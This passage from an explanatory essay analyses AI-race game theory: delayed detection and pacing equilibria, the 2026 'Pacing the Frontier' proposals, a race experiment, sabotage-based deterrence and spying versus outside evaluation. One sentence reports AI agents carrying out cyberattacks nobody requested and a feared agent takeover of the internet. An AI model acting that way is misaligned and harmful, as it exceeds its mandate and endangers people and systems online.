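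Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay that averages 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival is creating. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing, and endless racing can become an equilibrium, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Equilibria in which both firms stop also remain.

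In the paper's main numerical example, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. Each firm gets 10 if both stop at once and about 1.2 if they race forever. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay in news is more than 15 times that long, so even a slow newspaper would be fast enough to rule it out. Less patient firms need quicker news. If the discount rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the limit falls to 3 units.

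Slow information therefore does little to explain why firms that trust each other would race, at least with these numbers. Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by assuming that each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the rival sees. Two firms willing to stop could still do so together on an agreed date, but each would be tempted to continue a little longer and stop only after confirming that the other had.

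Faster detection makes it more tempting to wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped. If the rival does stop, waiting is worth about 4.4 when the average delay is 3.3 units and about 6.9 when it is 1 unit, compared with 10 for stopping on time. If the rival will never stop, waiting is better than stopping alone by about 0.4, whatever the delay. With an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, a firm should therefore stop on the agreed date if the average delay is 3.3 units, but wait if it is 1 unit.

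If detection becomes faster still, a firm can risk stopping first without an agreed date, because a willing rival will notice and follow almost at once. The next table shows all three stages at 8% trust.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two firms that are willing to stop may do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Stop together immediately, or race forever |
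| Between about 2.3 and 0.56 units | Race forever |
| Less than about 0.56 units | Stop, though they may still race forever with some probability |

The last row does not guarantee that two willing firms will stop racing. Even with instant detection, the model shows only that their chance of racing forever is at most 30%.

Faster news initially does harm within a narrow range of trust, from about 7% to 12% in this example. Above that range, faster detection only helps, and below about 5% no speed is enough. A small improvement in monitoring is therefore unlikely to make matters worse. The risk still matters for planning, because two countries with very little trust could install a monitoring system that is good enough to encourage waiting but too slow to reward the side that stops first.

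### Slowing down when models are hidden

Labs are more likely to slow down than to stop forever. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's technology is above the threshold. The firms can "pace" by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises. Each firm keeps to this pace because it expects the other to race if it speeds up itself.

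Hidden internal models weaken that threat, since a firm can build a lead before its rival sees anything. In the paper's model, if the risk above the threshold is low, a firm gains by racing even when its rival finds out at once, so no amount of transparency makes pacing last. If the risk is high, the firms can sustain pacing however long models stay hidden. If it is in between, pacing can last only if the rival finds out within some time limit.

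The limit can be calculated. The table below assumes, for illustration, that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, that each firm discounts the future at 30% a year, and that a year of full-speed progress raises the logarithm of a firm's profit rate by 0.5 and lowers the logarithm of its rival's by 0.3. The risk is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Rate of disasters per year while above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
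|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

The speed of information matters only in the upper rows. At a rate of 0.12, cutting the delay from a year to three months would make pacing possible, while at 0.20 either delay would be short enough. Below 0.10, better information about its rival could not change a firm's choice unless the firm believed the danger was greater.

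Both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every delay. Openness about internal models allows two firms to match each other's pace, but they still have to agree to do it. The firms in the model care only about profit, and firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to slow down.

### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its argument that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Fudenberg and Koh describe it as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

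In September, Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, so a lab leader who persuades competitors that the risk is real makes a slower pace more likely to hold.

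Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any promise, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. Fudenberg and Koh likewise argue that evaluators can shorten the time it takes a rival to discover a company's internal advance.

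Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that other lab leaders endorsed the call within days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading lab keeps its advantage if it persuades everyone to slow down together, so a competitor can reasonably ask whether the proposal is about safety. Giving outside evaluators access partly addresses that suspicion because they can check whether Anthropic is slowing down too.

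*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. According to Parekh, Anthropic will also voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and will delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

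A rival can read about the 14-day wait immediately but can't see from outside whether Anthropic is keeping to it. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took 11 weeks, enough time for five such waits. Evaluators based permanently inside the company could report a breach much sooner. The wait is also short enough that Anthropic gives up little by going first, so competitors learn less from it about the company's willingness to slow down than they would from a bigger sacrifice.

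### An experiment on falling behind

The models assume that developers calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people chose in an experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points that round than Safe would have, whatever the other player chose.

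The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

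The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. A separate test of each player's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponents and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This held in both versions of the full analysis (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002).

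The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was slightly smaller and could easily be chance (p = 0.113). But after a player chose Unsafe, a lead slightly raised the estimated chance of choosing it again. Since the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

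The study also can't show whether information makes people more careful, because every pair could see everything. A version that hid the opponent's progress from half the pairs would test Emery-Xu and colleagues' theory. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, while the models concern disasters that hurt everyone. Still, the imitation result suggests that information about a rival's conduct may matter as much as information about its capability. News that a competitor has skipped its safety tests could lead other labs to skip theirs, and proof that it has completed them could make this less likely.

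### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, propose making mutual observation the basis of international security. They argue that states will not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. Knowing this, each side would hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

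To keep it stable, they recommend that rivals talk to each other, develop ways to verify claims, prepare means of sabotage, and put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The rivals would also have to watch each other closely. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes four objections to this last requirement.

Arnold argues first that states would watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to observe, but a new algorithm or a better way to learn from data may matter more, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested. His second objection is that a breakthrough might come and go before a foreign intelligence agency had understood it, and a government that feared this might attack early to be safe. Third, he says that many labs, some with several sites, are developing advanced AI, which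 spreads intelligence services thin. He thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate than American ones, although their open models make part of their work visible.

His last objection is that a spy who can report how close a rival is to superintelligence can often steal its methods too, and the rival can't tell which the spy came to do. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information that made its own programme look less advanced.

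False alarms and missed warnings would both be harmful. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and an agency would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the rival were close and 10% of the time if it weren't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is close is only 32%, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate some of this. They say states must learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody destroys a data centre that merely runs consumer services, and they hope AI will eventually help with verification. Arnold replies that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. In the proposal's defence, deterrence doesn't need perfect observation, because a government that expects its rivals to discover a secret project half the time may decide not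 to start one. But this addresses only the risk of missing a real project. A state may also mistake a harmless data centre for a threat, and the 32% in the example suggests that this mistake could be more common.

The third objection is probably the weakest for now, since the largest training runs still need huge, visible sites. The first is harder to answer, because satellite images can show roughly how many chips a rival has but not how it uses them.

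### Why the source of the information matters

A spy and an outside evaluator could both tell a government that it is well ahead of a rival. In the models above, that news has the same effect whichever source it comes from. In practice, spying and outside evaluation also change the race in different ways.

A spy who works for the laggard may bring home techniques that shrink the gap. If the leader discovers the theft, enmity may also rise. Emery-Xu and colleagues' rule for the extreme case, in which the better performer always wins, sets the leader's safety equal to the gap divided by η, so it can account for both changes. The table starts with a gap of 0.6 and enmity of 0.6.

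| How the laggard learns about the leader | Gap | Enmity (η) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader discloses its level, and nothing else changes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| A spy reports the level, and the leader finds out | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A spy also steals techniques, and nobody notices | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A spy also steals techniques, and the leader finds out | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

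The numbers are made up, and the rule exaggerates the danger in races where luck matters. The second and third rows would also swap places if the laggard gained less from the theft, leaving a gap of more than 0.4. But all three kinds of spying leave the race more dangerous than disclosure does. The model leaves out one possible benefit of spreading techniques, which is that a leader can offer its knowledge in return for the laggard's restraint. Stafford and Trager's pact relies on this exchange, but theft doesn't bring the benefit because the thief gets the knowledge without promising anything.

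Disclosure also has problems. If the gap between rivals is small, an honest statement of capability may start the scramble that Armstrong and colleagues described. An unproven boast can do the same, as Khrushchev's did. A lab that is behind may also prefer to say nothing.

An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by reporting on conduct instead of capability. If two labs agreed to work at half speed, each would need to know only whether the other was complying. A monthly "yes" or "no" from someone inside each lab would limit any secret lead to about two weeks of full-speed work, without revealing either lab's methods or how close the race was. The evaluator would have to define "half speed" in terms it could check, such as the computing power a lab uses for training, and a lab might still progress faster by using that power more efficiently.

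Both sides must also trust the evaluator. American labs might accept METR's findings about one another, but a Chinese lab has little reason to trust a nonprofit in Berkeley, and American officials would doubt an evaluator chosen in Beijing. Amodei's third step depends on solving this problem, and he concedes that verifying compliance will be difficult. Until then, each government will probably keep spying to check what the other discloses. It could lower the danger by telling its agents to find out whether the other side is keeping its promises and not to steal training methods, but the other side couldn't know that it had done so.
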